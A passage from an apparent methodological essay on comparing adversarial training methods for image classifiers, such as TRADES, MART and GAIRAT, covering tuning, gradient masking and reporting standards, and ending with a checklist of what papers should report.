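Using the same attack on every model therefore doesn't guarantee an equal test. An attack that works well against a model trained with plain PGD may work badly against one trained with an unusual loss, so the comparison can favour the new loss even when the settings match. A fair comparison requires equal effort to break each model, which usually means designing an attack around whatever the new method changed.

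Tuning can make comparisons of adversarial training methods less reliable, because a longer search that uses a weak attack may just find settings that mask gradients. For example, a search guided by PGD-10 could favour the unstable TRADES runs on CIFAR-100. This differs from metric learning, where a longer search on held-out classes should give a better model. Equal tuning is fair only if a strong attack guides it, which takes more compute.

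### In defence of the method papers

TRADES has held up better than many of the methods in these audits. About one percentage point of its original lead on CIFAR-10 remains under matched settings and strong attacks. TRADES needs little extra compute but loses some clean accuracy.

The released TRADES code also contained a second contribution, early stopping by epoch, which the paper did not highlight. Pang and colleagues credit the code with the first use of this technique in adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues had therefore found a better way to train, but it was a mistake to credit all of the improvement to the loss.

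An old method can also receive too little credit. Before Pang and colleagues' study, the AutoAttack record on CIFAR-10 without extra images was 53.74%, set by a method newer than TRADES on a WRN-34-20. Pang and colleagues reached 54.39% with TRADES on the same type of network, mainly by raising the weight decay. They urge other researchers to rerun earlier defences with well-tuned settings, and some of those defences may be better than their published scores suggest.

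A paper can contain findings that hold even if its reported gain doesn't exist. Musgrave and colleagues argue that the paper's explanation of such a gain must be wrong too, which is true but doesn't apply to its other findings. The TRADES theorem holds however the loss scores on CIFAR-10. MART's lead mostly disappeared, but its experiment on misclassified training images doesn't depend on that lead. GAIRAT failed as a defence, and investigating why showed that an attack can be weak even when its gradients haven't vanished.

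### What a paper should report

To credit a gain to a new loss, a paper needs at least the following.

1. **The final recipe with plain PGD training in place of the new loss.** Everything else stays the same, including weight averaging and any other additions. This gives the credit that the loss earns when it comes last. If a group can afford only one extra experiment, it should be this one.
2. **All the settings, including defaults in the code.** The epoch at which training stops, the weight decay and the batch size have each moved robust accuracy by about as much as TRADES did, or more.
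3. **The amount of tuning for each method.** This means the number of configurations tried, the range of values searched, and the held-out images and attack that decided the choice.
4. **Clean and robust accuracy at several points.** The new loss should appear with several values of its penalty weight, next to plain PGD training with several training limits.
5. **AutoAttack on every model, and an attack aimed at the new method.** The second attack should target whatever the method changes, such as the scale of the logits or the meaning of the outputs.
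6. **The average and spread of at least three runs per method.** With the variation that Gowal and colleagues measured, three runs of each loss would give the difference a standard error of about 0.2 points from training alone. That is enough to detect a one-point lead, but not one of 0.3 points.
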